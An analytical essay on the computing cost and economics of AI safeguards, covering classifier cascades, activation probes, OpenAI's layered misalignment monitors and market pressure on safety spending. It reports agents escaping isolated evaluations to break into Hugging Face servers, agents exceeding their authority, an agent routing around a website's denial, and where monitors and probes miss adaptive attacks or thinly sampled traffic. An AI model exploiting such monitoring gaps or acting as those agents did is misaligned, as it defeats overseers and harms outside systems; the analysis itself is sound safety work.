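Cunningham and colleagues used a first-stage model about a third of the size and cost of the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, less than half as much. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, which matches the share the team reports.

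The arrangement works because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to a closer look, whereas a single classifier that flagged 10% of ordinary traffic would ruin the product. The developer can therefore set a weak model to flag anything remotely suspicious. But the second stage never sees what the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. For this reason the team set the first threshold so that it caught the vast majority of attacks from internal testing.

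Relative cost dropped from 150 to 27.8, a factor of 5.4. The cascade explains only part of the drop, because a newer and better-optimised second-stage classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, cut the cost by a factor of about three on its own. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 the formula predicts, so the published figures aren't exactly consistent.

Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of these attacks got answers to all the questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

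By the same formula, the first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining cost. A more selective threshold could therefore save at most 23%, and only if the first stage escalated nothing. To save much more, the team needed a cheaper first stage.

### Why a probe is nearly free

A classifier that is a separate language model does most of its computation running every token through all its layers, to turn the text into a form it can classify. But the main model has already processed the same tokens to write its answer. At each layer, it produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its *activations*, which represent information the model has extracted from the text so far. The software normally uses these once and discards them, but a probe takes them as its input.

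The kind that Anthropic used is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

*z* = *w₁a₁* + *w₂a₂* + … + *b*,

where the *a*'s are the activations for one token, the *w*'s are weights that the probe learned in training, and *b* is the constant. A standard function then squeezes *z* into a probability of harm between 0 and 1.

The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a 27-billion-weight model that they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, Cunningham and colleagues get 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate small model with four billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. By the same rule, the main model needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less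 than a thousandth of a percent to the main model's computation.

Training a probe that works on a stream of text was harder than running one. Each training conversation has a single label, but the probe has to score every token. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly, and a simple training method would teach the probe to give those openings high scores too. The team averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word can't set off the alarm. It also gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scored highest. A token's weight is proportional to exp(*z*), where *z* is its score, so a token that scores 3 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores −2. As a result, the harmless opening of a harmful conversation has almost no effect on training, but a high score in a harmless conversation is penalized heavily.

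The best probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks. It did better than the light first-stage classifier and almost as well as the Haiku-based one. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which would be a problem if it made the final decision.

Probes and classifiers also make different mistakes. The team found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's therefore caught more attacks than using either one alone or averaging two classifiers.

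In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange as the main model writes and escalates any that pass a threshold to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier. On a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. With *c₁* close to zero, the formula gives 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about one-eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433, which matches the reduction the team reports.

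| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

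The cost fell by a factor of nearly 30, which fits the arithmetic. The improvement in protection is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the rebuilt older one, testers would have found about 4 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none by luck about one time in nine. But testers of the last two systems had higher rewards and could see sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made success easier. It seems safe to say that protection did not get worse, and it probably got better.

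Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38 percentage points that the original system added, but that increase was not statistically significant. The drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt version's 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

### The overhead in absolute terms

The relative cost of 3.5 is measured against another safeguard, not against the computing needed to answer, so it doesn't mean an overhead of 3.5%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an absolute overhead of roughly 1% in computing if the system ran on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, which is the figure used in the earlier break-even example.

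The choice of Opus 4.0 matters. As a share of the serving cost *c*, the overhead of a cascade is

*o* = (*c₁* + *p* × *c₂*) / *c*.

The same check adds a larger percentage overhead when the main model is cheaper. If the answer cost a fifth as much as Opus 4.0's, the overhead would be about 5%. By the same formula, an overhead of 1% with 5.5% of traffic escalated implies that running the second-stage classifier on every exchange would cost about 18% as much as the answers, if escalated exchanges are of average length and Opus traffic resembles Sonnet's. That is not far from the 2025 system's 23.7%, so most of the saving comes from running the expensive check less often.

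The overhead also depends on how many suspicious-looking exchanges a product receives. At a chemistry company, far more than 5.5% of ordinary traffic might resemble the topics the probe detects. If half of it did, the overhead would rise to about 9%.

The 1% figure covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that also checks for hacking or other misuse needs more classifiers or broader ones. They can all use the same activations, so extra probes add almost no computation, but each new domain sends more traffic to a second stage. In OpenAI's system for biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier likewise picks out the relevant content and passes it to Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner is a reasoning model, which makes *c₂* much larger and may be part of the reason that OpenAI's safety computing has run as high as 16%.

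The running cost also excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system. Anthropic paid rewards of up to $35,000 for successful attacks, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version alone. A probe works on one model's activations, so a new main model needs a new probe, though training one is cheap. Cunningham and colleagues add that faults in the surrounding software can make a good classifier ineffective. In the 2024 test, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it.

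### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Anthropic's results would mean less if no other developer could reproduce the savings. Kramár and colleagues worked on a harder problem, detecting when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests look much like legitimate security work and somewhat like ordinary programming. The researchers' probes classify only the user's input, not the model's answer.

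They compared probes with language models prompted to classify each request. They ranked both by a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and a check that often interrupted ordinary users would do more harm than good. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%. The team's selected probe had 2.64%, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

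Their cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's because the probe can either accept or flag a request on its own. It accepts requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends only those in between to the language model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Ignoring the probe's cost and assuming escalated requests are of average length, that corresponds to sending about 2% of requests to Flash. The error was lowest when the cascade sent about 8%. Sending more made it worse, because Flash then overruled the probe where the probe was right. The error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading too much into the order of methods with similar scores. The main result, that the combination is at least as good as the expensive model and far cheaper, agrees with Anthropic's.

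The study also found where probes fail, as the breakdown for four of the classifiers shows.

| Classifier | Combined error | Ordinary short requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe (older design) | 3.53% | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
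| Simple averaging probe | 6.18% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The older designs miss most attacks in long inputs. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and when a probe averages its scores over a long prompt, a short harmful passage has little effect on the result. The simple probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones. The attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight to, but it still averages over the whole prompt, and it missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts.

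One remedy, training on long inputs, worked and gave an error of 2.38%. But the activations for prompts of that length don't fit in the training chips' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe avoids most of that expense. It takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps only the highest result, so a short passage counts for as much in a long prompt as in a short one. Trained on short inputs alone, it missed only 3% of long attacks.

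The team also used AlphaEvolve, an automated system that has a language model rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the best had an error of 2.53%, close to the figure for training on long inputs. All of this work adds to the safeguard's fixed cost, but a design that generalises from short inputs saves money each time the developer has to train a new probe.

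Kramár and colleagues did not solve the problem of attackers who adapt. For the last column of the table, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks to make them harder to recognise. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these, and Flash itself missed 20.7%. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite other work arguing that doing so may be extremely difficult or even impossible. They had found safety training inadequate for the same reason, so run-time checks can't be presented as the solution to determined attackers. Classifiers held up much better in Anthropic's tests, but those tests covered a narrower subject, where dangerous and harmless requests are easier to tell apart, and the classifiers included a second stage that takes far more compute than a probe alone.

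Google has nevertheless put probes of this kind into the Gemini products that people use. The remaining argument for checks that determined attackers can sometimes beat is that attacking them takes many attempts. Testers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. In a real product, the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers and retrain the classifiers on what it finds. Sharma and colleagues expected to do this, and gave it as a reason why the public test was easier for attackers than real use would be. This response works less well against attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts, or who develop the attack on another model and need only a few tries on the target.

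## The case for spending most on the riskiest work

A mistake by a language model could do serious damage in only a small share of its work. The risk is particularly high when the model works as an *agent*, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent might transfer money or change the code that trains the next model. Safety training and classifiers that read every exchange spread the cost of safety over harmless and dangerous work alike. A developer could instead check most work lightly and spend heavily on the small part where a mistake could be catastrophic.

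If this works, it weakens the usual objection to expensive safety methods, that a company paying a large alignment tax will lose customers to a cheaper rival. The objection assumes that the company pays the tax on all its work. If it pays on only a thousandth of its work, even a very high tax rate adds only modestly to its total costs.

### The arithmetic

Let *k* be the cost of a check as a multiple of the cost of the action it covers, and let *p* be the share of actions that get the check. If choosing those actions costs almost nothing, the overhead is

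*o* = *p* × *k*,

which is the cascade formula with a free first stage. A check that costs 100 times as much as the action, applied to 0.1% of actions, adds 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, or 10%. That is less than half the overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. Applied to everything, the same check would multiply the developer's bill by 101.

A developer that spends a hundred times the normal amount on its riskiest work can use protections that no developer could afford on ordinary traffic. Best-of-16 sampling adds only 15 times the cost of a normal answer. The developer could also have several different models check each step before it takes effect, or give the task to a slower model that researchers have tested much more heavily. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, has studied several such measures in its work on AI control, which aims to keep a model safe even if it is working against its developer.

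The 10% figure holds only if the developer knows which action in each thousand is dangerous. Suppose the sorting step has to flag 5% of actions to be sure of catching the dangerous 0.1%. The overhead is then 0.05 × 100 = 5, or 500%, and 49 of every 50 flagged actions are harmless. The sorter wrongly flags only about 4.9% of harmless actions, but dangerous actions are so rare that these false alarms account for nearly all the overhead. Each further percentage point of false alarms adds another 100 percentage points of overhead.

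Published escalation rates are closer to 5% than to 0.1%. Anthropic's probe for weapons topics sent 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, and Google DeepMind's cascade for hacking requests made the fewest errors when it sent about 8%. Neither team was trying to isolate the riskiest thousandth of its traffic, so these rates are only a rough guide. But a developer that flags 5.5% of actions and accepts a 10% overhead can spend at most 1.8 times the cost of an action on checking it. That covers a second opinion from a comparable model, but not an investigation that costs a hundred times as much as the action.

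A middle stage recovers much of the saving. Suppose a reviewer that costs as much as the action looks at the flagged 5% of actions and passes on 0.2% of all actions, half of them truly dangerous. The reviewer adds 5% to the cost and the final check, which costs 100 times as much as the action, adds 20%, so the overhead is 25% instead of 500%. As in any cascade, the extra stage could also miss a dangerous action.

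The formula also treats all actions as equally long, but risky work is probably longer than average. If the dangerous 0.1% of actions are agent tasks that use ten times as much computing as the average action, checking each one with 100 times the computing it used adds 100% to the total, even with perfect sorting. The overhead depends on the risky work's share of the computing.

### Finding the risky work in advance

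A developer can try to recognise risky tasks, or it can arrange the work so that dangerous steps are possible in only a few places.

A developer can often tell how risky a task is from the kind of task, without judging every step. Work on training or releasing a frontier model is an obvious candidate for expensive checks, and migrating a large company's live database is plainly riskier than migrating a test copy on a laptop. Customers would also sort some tasks by risk themselves. If a developer sold a much more reliable agent at 100 times the usual price, people would presumably buy it for the jobs where a mistake would harm them most.

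This kind of sorting works better for accidents than for misuse, because customers mainly consider their own losses. A company has good reason to pay for a careful agent when its own records are at risk, but less reason when the likely victims are strangers. Someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to pay for a careful agent.

Confining the risk avoids some of this guesswork. Companies already do this with money by letting only a few trusted employees make payments, while everyone else submits requests. Similarly, one agent could look up a supplier, check an invoice and draft a payment, but only a separate, heavily checked agent could send it. If 1,000 steps lead to one payment, and the check uses as much computing as 100 steps, the overhead is 10%. Because the software allows payments at only one point, no classifier is needed to identify dangerous steps, and the false alarms that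 raised the overhead to 500% mostly disappear.

Confinement still depends on someone foreseeing what could go wrong, and the check at the payment step may need to read all 1,000 earlier steps to tell whether the payment is legitimate. Confinement can also be expensive to set up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes moving the company's research workloads into more strictly isolated environments, with the strictest rules for work involving GPT-6 Astra, cyber models or cybersecurity. The company wrote that this had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", including a temporary halt to some training. Those costs are mostly engineering time and lost research time, so they behave more like *F* than like *ocQ*.

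OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* applies a similar division across a model's life. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and relies on protections that work at scale once customers have access.

Some risks build up over many steps. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University describes agents that gain access to more tools over time, until they are doing far more than anyone approved. "Nothing dramatic happens in any single moment", he says. A developer looking for the riskiest 0.1% of actions would find nothing to flag here and would have to check the whole run, which involves far more computing than any one action.

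### What OpenAI's 20% covers

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best public test of the argument, because the company first concentrated its monitoring and then had to widen it. Until that summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, which were its staff's use of frontier models and its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs. It did not monitor all training and use that involved tools.

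In July, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article in a Spanish-language technology publication, the incident began in evaluations where OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running. OpenAI had instead put its monitoring where it expected the most danger.

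By August 18, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also required monitoring for all tool use by Astra, having decided on August 7 that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI estimated the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and said it varied substantially between workloads.

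The 20% is a share of the monitored inference, not of all OpenAI's computing. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses inference when the model attempts many tasks, but the developer's later adjustment of the weights is a separate computation. If monitored inference used a quarter of a company's computing, monitoring would add 5% to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says monitoring takes a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high. Even in a cluster that ran only monitored inference and the monitoring itself, monitoring would use a sixth of the machines.

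The estimate also reflects internal research, according to a spokesperson cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The cost of monitoring a training run grows with the length of the run but not with the number of customer queries, so for the finished model it is part of *F*. In September, OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and that part of the cost does grow with traffic.

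OpenAI gave no figure for monitoring customers' tool use. As an illustration, if that monitoring also costs 20%, and tool use makes up a third of the serving bill, the overhead on the whole bill is about 6.7%. On a bill the size of Anthropic's $2.38 billion for the first half of 2026, that would be about $160 million. The true figure could be quite different, because the external system lacks some parts of the internal one. Diario TI reports that it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff, and that it covers tool use through one of the company's developer interfaces but not another.

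For the workloads it covers, OpenAI's system has a *p* of 100% and an average *k* of about 0.2, unlike the example of a hundredfold check on one action in a thousand. OpenAI chose the categories by how capable the model is and whether it has tools, a crude method, but one that requires little guesswork. It then concentrates its spending further within those categories.

### Why agents cost more to check than chat

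The 20% is about twenty times the overhead that Anthropic reports for its latest weapons classifiers. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's classifiers look for a few kinds of weapons information, while OpenAI's monitors look for any sign that a model is deceiving people, exceeding its authority or manipulating a test. Much of the rest probably comes from the kind of work OpenAI is checking.

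The average exchange in Anthropic's sample of Claude traffic had about 20,000 tokens. An agent's transcript, which includes its reasoning, commands and all tool outputs, can run to millions. A probe adds very little compute however long the transcript gets, but a separate reviewing model has to process all of it.

The reviewer often has to process the same text repeatedly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an agent was asked to summarise public data on medical spending. When the Australian Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. Arora told The Indian Express that monitoring should treat this pattern as a red flag. But the second attempt looks like an ordinary request on its own, so the reviewer also needs the earlier refusal and the original instructions.

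Suppose an agent takes *n* steps and each adds *t* tokens to the transcript. A reviewer that reads the transcript once at the end processes *nt* tokens. A reviewer that rereads everything after each step processes

*t* + 2*t* + … + *nt* = *tn*(*n* + 1)/2.

With 200 steps of 1,500 tokens, reading the transcript once takes 300,000 tokens, and rereading all of it so far at every step takes about 30 million, a hundred times as many. If caching cuts the price of text the reviewer has already processed by 90%, reviewing at every step costs as much as about 3.3 million uncached tokens, or 11 readings. Reviewing every 20 steps with caching costs about as much as one and a half readings.

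The cost therefore depends largely on the interval between reviews, and a longer interval gives the agent more time to do damage before anyone notices. These ratios exaggerate the effect on *o*, however, because the serving cost *c* also rises as the agent processes its own growing context at every step.

When an AI uses tools, reading alone may not show whether a command was harmless, so a reviewer may have to run the code or look at records of what it changed. When several agents work together, each may look innocent on its own, so the reviewer has to compare their transcripts.

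The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how large these costs can get. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the agents' message board, which was stored as about 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI models to do much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 in API credits. The team asked OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million.

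That comes to about $300 per transcript, though some of the money was spent on the message board. Reading 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each would take less than two hours at the lowest of those limits, so the investigators probably went over them many times. A developer could pay for this after a serious incident, but not for every task its agents do.

Leaving work unmonitored can also cost money later. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has been reviewing past agent data to find out how far its agents exceeded their authority, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The newspaper doesn't give a source for the figure, and some of the review might have been necessary even if the agents had been monitored well.

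### A spending schedule in four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes a cascade of four automated layers followed by a human response.

| Layer | What it does | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Look for worrying patterns in the model's activations | Monitored traffic, except frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
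| 1. Reviewing model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Whatever the probes flag, a random 5% of what they don't flag, and all the traffic that skips them |
| 2. Investigating agent | Reads the agent's full history and can run code in isolation | Cases the reviewing model flags |
| 3. Automated investigation | Compares the transcript with network logs and other records | Cases from sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and training runs |

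OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. If, hypothetically, the probes flag 5% of traffic, the reviewing model reads that 5% plus a random 5% of the rest, or 9.75% in total. On frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic, it reads everything, about ten times as much for the same amount of work. If reading everything took compute equal to 20% of the monitored inference, screening with probes would reduce that to about 2%.

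The system therefore spends most on the work OpenAI considers most dangerous, because that work skips the cheapest filter. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives the probes' sensitivity as the reason for skipping it. Presumably, probes tuned to flag anything suspicious would flag so much of this traffic that they would save little. In August, OpenAI described activation classifiers running on every token the model produced. If some workloads have since started skipping that stage, the 20% estimate may be out of date.

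For these two kinds of traffic, the reviewing model runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context. Reviewing before a summary replaces the original text makes sense, because that text then drops out of the agent's context. The company is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes, which should raise the cost for agents that run for long periods without stopping.

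Human attention is scarcer than computing power. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from running alerts around the clock for every workload. Alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour, alerts from other workloads can page them only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic.

If the automated layers reviewed a million agent sessions a day and raised a false alarm on one in 10,000, staff would have 100 to investigate each day. The last stage therefore has to be far more accurate than the probes, or staff will stop investigating its alerts.

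OpenAI offers evidence that the spending achieves something. When it replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, its current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real attack reached Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI rebuilt the monitoring after studying this incident, so the replay was an easy test.

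The September case is better evidence because nobody staged it. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The case also supports spending on monitoring alongside confinement, since the isolation failed.

### What a random sample can find

The random 5% sample lets the developer estimate how much misconduct the probes miss. Without it, nobody would review the work that the probes clear, so their failures could go unnoticed. Each case of misconduct that the reviewing model finds in the sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic.

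The sample is much less useful for stopping any particular incident. If the probes miss a single dangerous session, even a catastrophic one, the reviewing model has a 5% chance of receiving it. If they miss *N* such sessions, the chance that at least one falls into the sample is 1 − 0.95^*N*, which passes 50% at 14 sessions and 90% at 45, so the sample will probably reveal a behaviour that appears in dozens of sessions.

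Anthropic sampled some of its traffic far more thinly. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares how the three companies monitor their own agents. It reports that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes automated review of transcripts after the work is done. The company maintains that monitors cover most of its high-risk internal use, but it reviews some traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it. At that rate, a problem would have to appear in about 350 sessions before the sample was more likely than not to include one of them.

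Some of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, occurred in this thinly sampled traffic. OpenAI had made much the same mistake, since its incident also began in cybersecurity evaluations outside the work it was monitoring most closely. The agents in these cases reached real systems, even though a developer might reasonably expect a test to be safer than real use because nothing in it is supposed to be real.

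Two companies are a small sample, and both had other safeguards that failed too. But specialists had strong reasons to sort the work carefully, and work they rated low priority still caused some of the year's best-known incidents. This is a serious problem for the hundredfold version of the argument, which leaves nearly all work with little or no checking. It is less serious for a layered system, which checks everything cheaply and spends more where there are signs of trouble.

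### A stronger monitor or wider coverage

Developers also must decide how capable a monitor to pay for. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on Terra and Luna, two models in the same family that are presumably cheaper to run. Sol had an advantage because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for it, and Diario TI notes that the company's post gives no detection rates. Still, the result agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that larger classifiers catch more attacks. According to Diario TI, however, Anthropic reviews internal use with monitors that are weaker than the models they watch.

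A fixed budget can buy a weak monitor on all traffic or a strong one on part of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak monitor catches 50% of the serious misconduct in the traffic it checks, and a strong one catches 80% but costs five times as much. The weak monitor on all traffic would then catch 50% of serious misconduct, while the strong monitor on a random fifth of traffic would catch only 16% for the same money.

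If the developer can pick the riskiest fifth, the strong monitor catches 80% of whatever misconduct that fifth contains. In general, let *h* be the share of serious misconduct in the selected traffic, *d₁* the detection rate of the weak monitor and *d₂* that of the strong one. Concentrating the budget catches more when

*h* × *d₂* > *d₁*,

which here means that the selected fifth must contain more than 62.5% of the misconduct. That is a much easier standard than finding the dangerous action in each thousand, and a sorter can meet it while making many mistakes. The required share rises as the weak monitor improves. If the weak monitor caught 70%, the selected fifth would have to contain 87.5%.

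The comparison changes if the most damaging cases are also the hardest to recognise, because a strong monitor may then be the only one that catches them. A developer that cares mainly about catastrophe might accept missing more minor misconduct to catch those cases. But enough of them would still have to fall in the traffic it selects for the strong monitor. In the summer of 2026, the categories that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen did not include the evaluations where their agents broke out.

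## The case that competition removes costly safeguards

Even a developer that divides its safety budget carefully has to sell its model against companies that may spend less on safety. Customers notice price, speed and refusals, but they rarely notice the harm a safeguard prevents, because most of it would fall on other people. A rival without the safeguard can charge less or start answering sooner, and over time it takes the developer's customers.

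The argument is strongest for safeguards that add a cost to every query. Once a developer has released a model, it has already spent *F* and can't get the money back, so the lowest price worth accepting for a query depends only on what that query costs to answer. Suppose two developers sell similar models that cost one cent per query, and only the first paid $5 million for safety training. In a price war, both can go down to one cent. If the first developer instead runs a safeguard with a 20% overhead, it can go no lower than 1.2 cents, and the second can charge 1.1 cents and still make money. Run-time safeguards are also easy to cut, since a manager who needs better quarterly results can save money the same day by reducing the share of traffic that a classifier covers.

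Jan Leike made a similar argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, especially for API products, whose customers can easily switch suppliers. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions than DALL·E 2 and more people adopted them, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways.

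### What a safeguard takes out of the margin

How much pressure a developer feels depends on its gross margin *g*, the share of revenue left after serving costs. Serving takes 1 − *g* of each dollar of sales. If the developer adds a safeguard and absorbs the cost, serving takes (1 − *g*)(1 + *o*), and the new margin is

1 − (1 − *g*)(1 + *o*) = *g* − *o*(1 − *g*).

The developer loses *o*(1 − *g*) of its revenue. To recover this without losing customers, it would have to raise its price by the same percentage.

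Published margins vary widely. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's share-sale filing that the company kept 12% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85% a year later. For OpenAI, *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* in The Decoder cites a report of a 33% adjusted margin in 2025. The leaked accounts described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* imply about 43%, presumably because they count costs differently. The table applies the formula to each margin.

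| Case | Margin before | With 1% overhead | With 20% overhead | Price rise that recovers the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50% | 49.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | 12.1% | 11.2% | −5.5% | 17.6% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | 85.4% | 85.2% | 82.5% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (The Decoder) | 33% | 32.3% | 19.6% | 13.4% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Jacobs) | 42.6% | 42.0% | 31.1% | 11.5% |

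These companies already ran some safeguards, so the table shows the effect of adding more. In early 2025, a further 20% overhead on all traffic would have made Anthropic lose money on its average sale. A year later, it would have cost the company about three cents per dollar of sales. If Leike is right that a 10% price difference is prohibitive, Anthropic could have absorbed or passed on an overhead of up to 68% in 2026 before reaching that threshold, while OpenAI, at a 33% margin, would have reached it at 15%. A 1% overhead makes almost no difference in any row.

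The 85% margin makes Anthropic look somewhat more profitable than it is, because it leaves out free use of Claude and the cost of developing models. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of free use at no more than $640 million for the half-year. Safeguards run on free queries too, and counting them raises the cost of a 20% overhead from 2.9 to 3.7 cents per dollar of sales. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* shows that counting half of research and development as a cost of sales would cut the margin to about 55.5%, though the choice of half is arbitrary. That change would leave the safeguard's cost at about three cents per dollar of sales, but this would be a larger share of the profit.

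Subscriptions leave developers less room to pass on the overhead, because a subscriber pays the same flat fee however many queries he sends. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI starts losing money on a ChatGPT Plus subscriber who uses more than 11.4% of the plan's limit, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000*. A 20% overhead would lower that threshold to 9.5%.

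### The price of scarce computing

The formula assumes that a developer can always buy more computing at its average cost. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing. For a company in that position, the cost of a safeguard includes lost sales, because the chips that run it could have served other customers.

In the extreme case where Anthropic could not add any chips for serving customers, a 20% overhead would mean its machines could answer only 1/1.2, or 83%, as many queries. On revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, that is a loss of about $2.7 billion, compared with $476 million if the company could buy 20% more computing at its average price. Even a 1% overhead would cost about $160 million instead of $24 million.

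In practice Anthropic did buy more computing capacity, and paid extra to get it quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than capacity it orders years ahead. Anthropic gave this spending as the largest reason for its operating loss. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also had to buy expensive capacity at short notice in 2025. The true cost of an extra safeguard therefore lies somewhere between the two estimates, and for a manager who is short of chips it is higher than the published margins suggest.

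### Customers who leave

Customers do switch AI models to save money. Flo Crivello, who runs the AI assistant start-up Lindy, said it had moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4 and saved millions of dollars, TechSpot reports. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University, expects more customers to switch, so that "the ability to charge a big premium for AI is going to diminish."

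But Anthropic would not have kept Lindy as a customer by dropping safeguards. It spent about 15 cents of each dollar it earned in early 2026 on serving its models. If a safeguard had added 20% to the cost of serving, it would have accounted for a sixth of that spending, and removing it would have allowed a price cut of about 2.5 cents on the dollar. DeepSeek was cheaper by far more than that. Most of the price gap came from the model's cost and the developer's margin.

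Price competition threatens safeguards because it could shrink those margins. If Anthropic's prices halved and its costs stayed the same, a 20% overhead would take 5.8 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 2.9. So far its costs have been falling too. The company says that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins". Falling costs create a smaller problem, since a 1% overhead would become about 1.7% if the serving cost fell by 40% and the cost of the check did not.

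Competition is strongest when a developer has published a model's weights. Many hosting companies can then sell the same model, and since the answers are identical, they compete mostly on price and speed. A host that added a safeguard that raised the cost of each query by 20% would charge more for the same answers.

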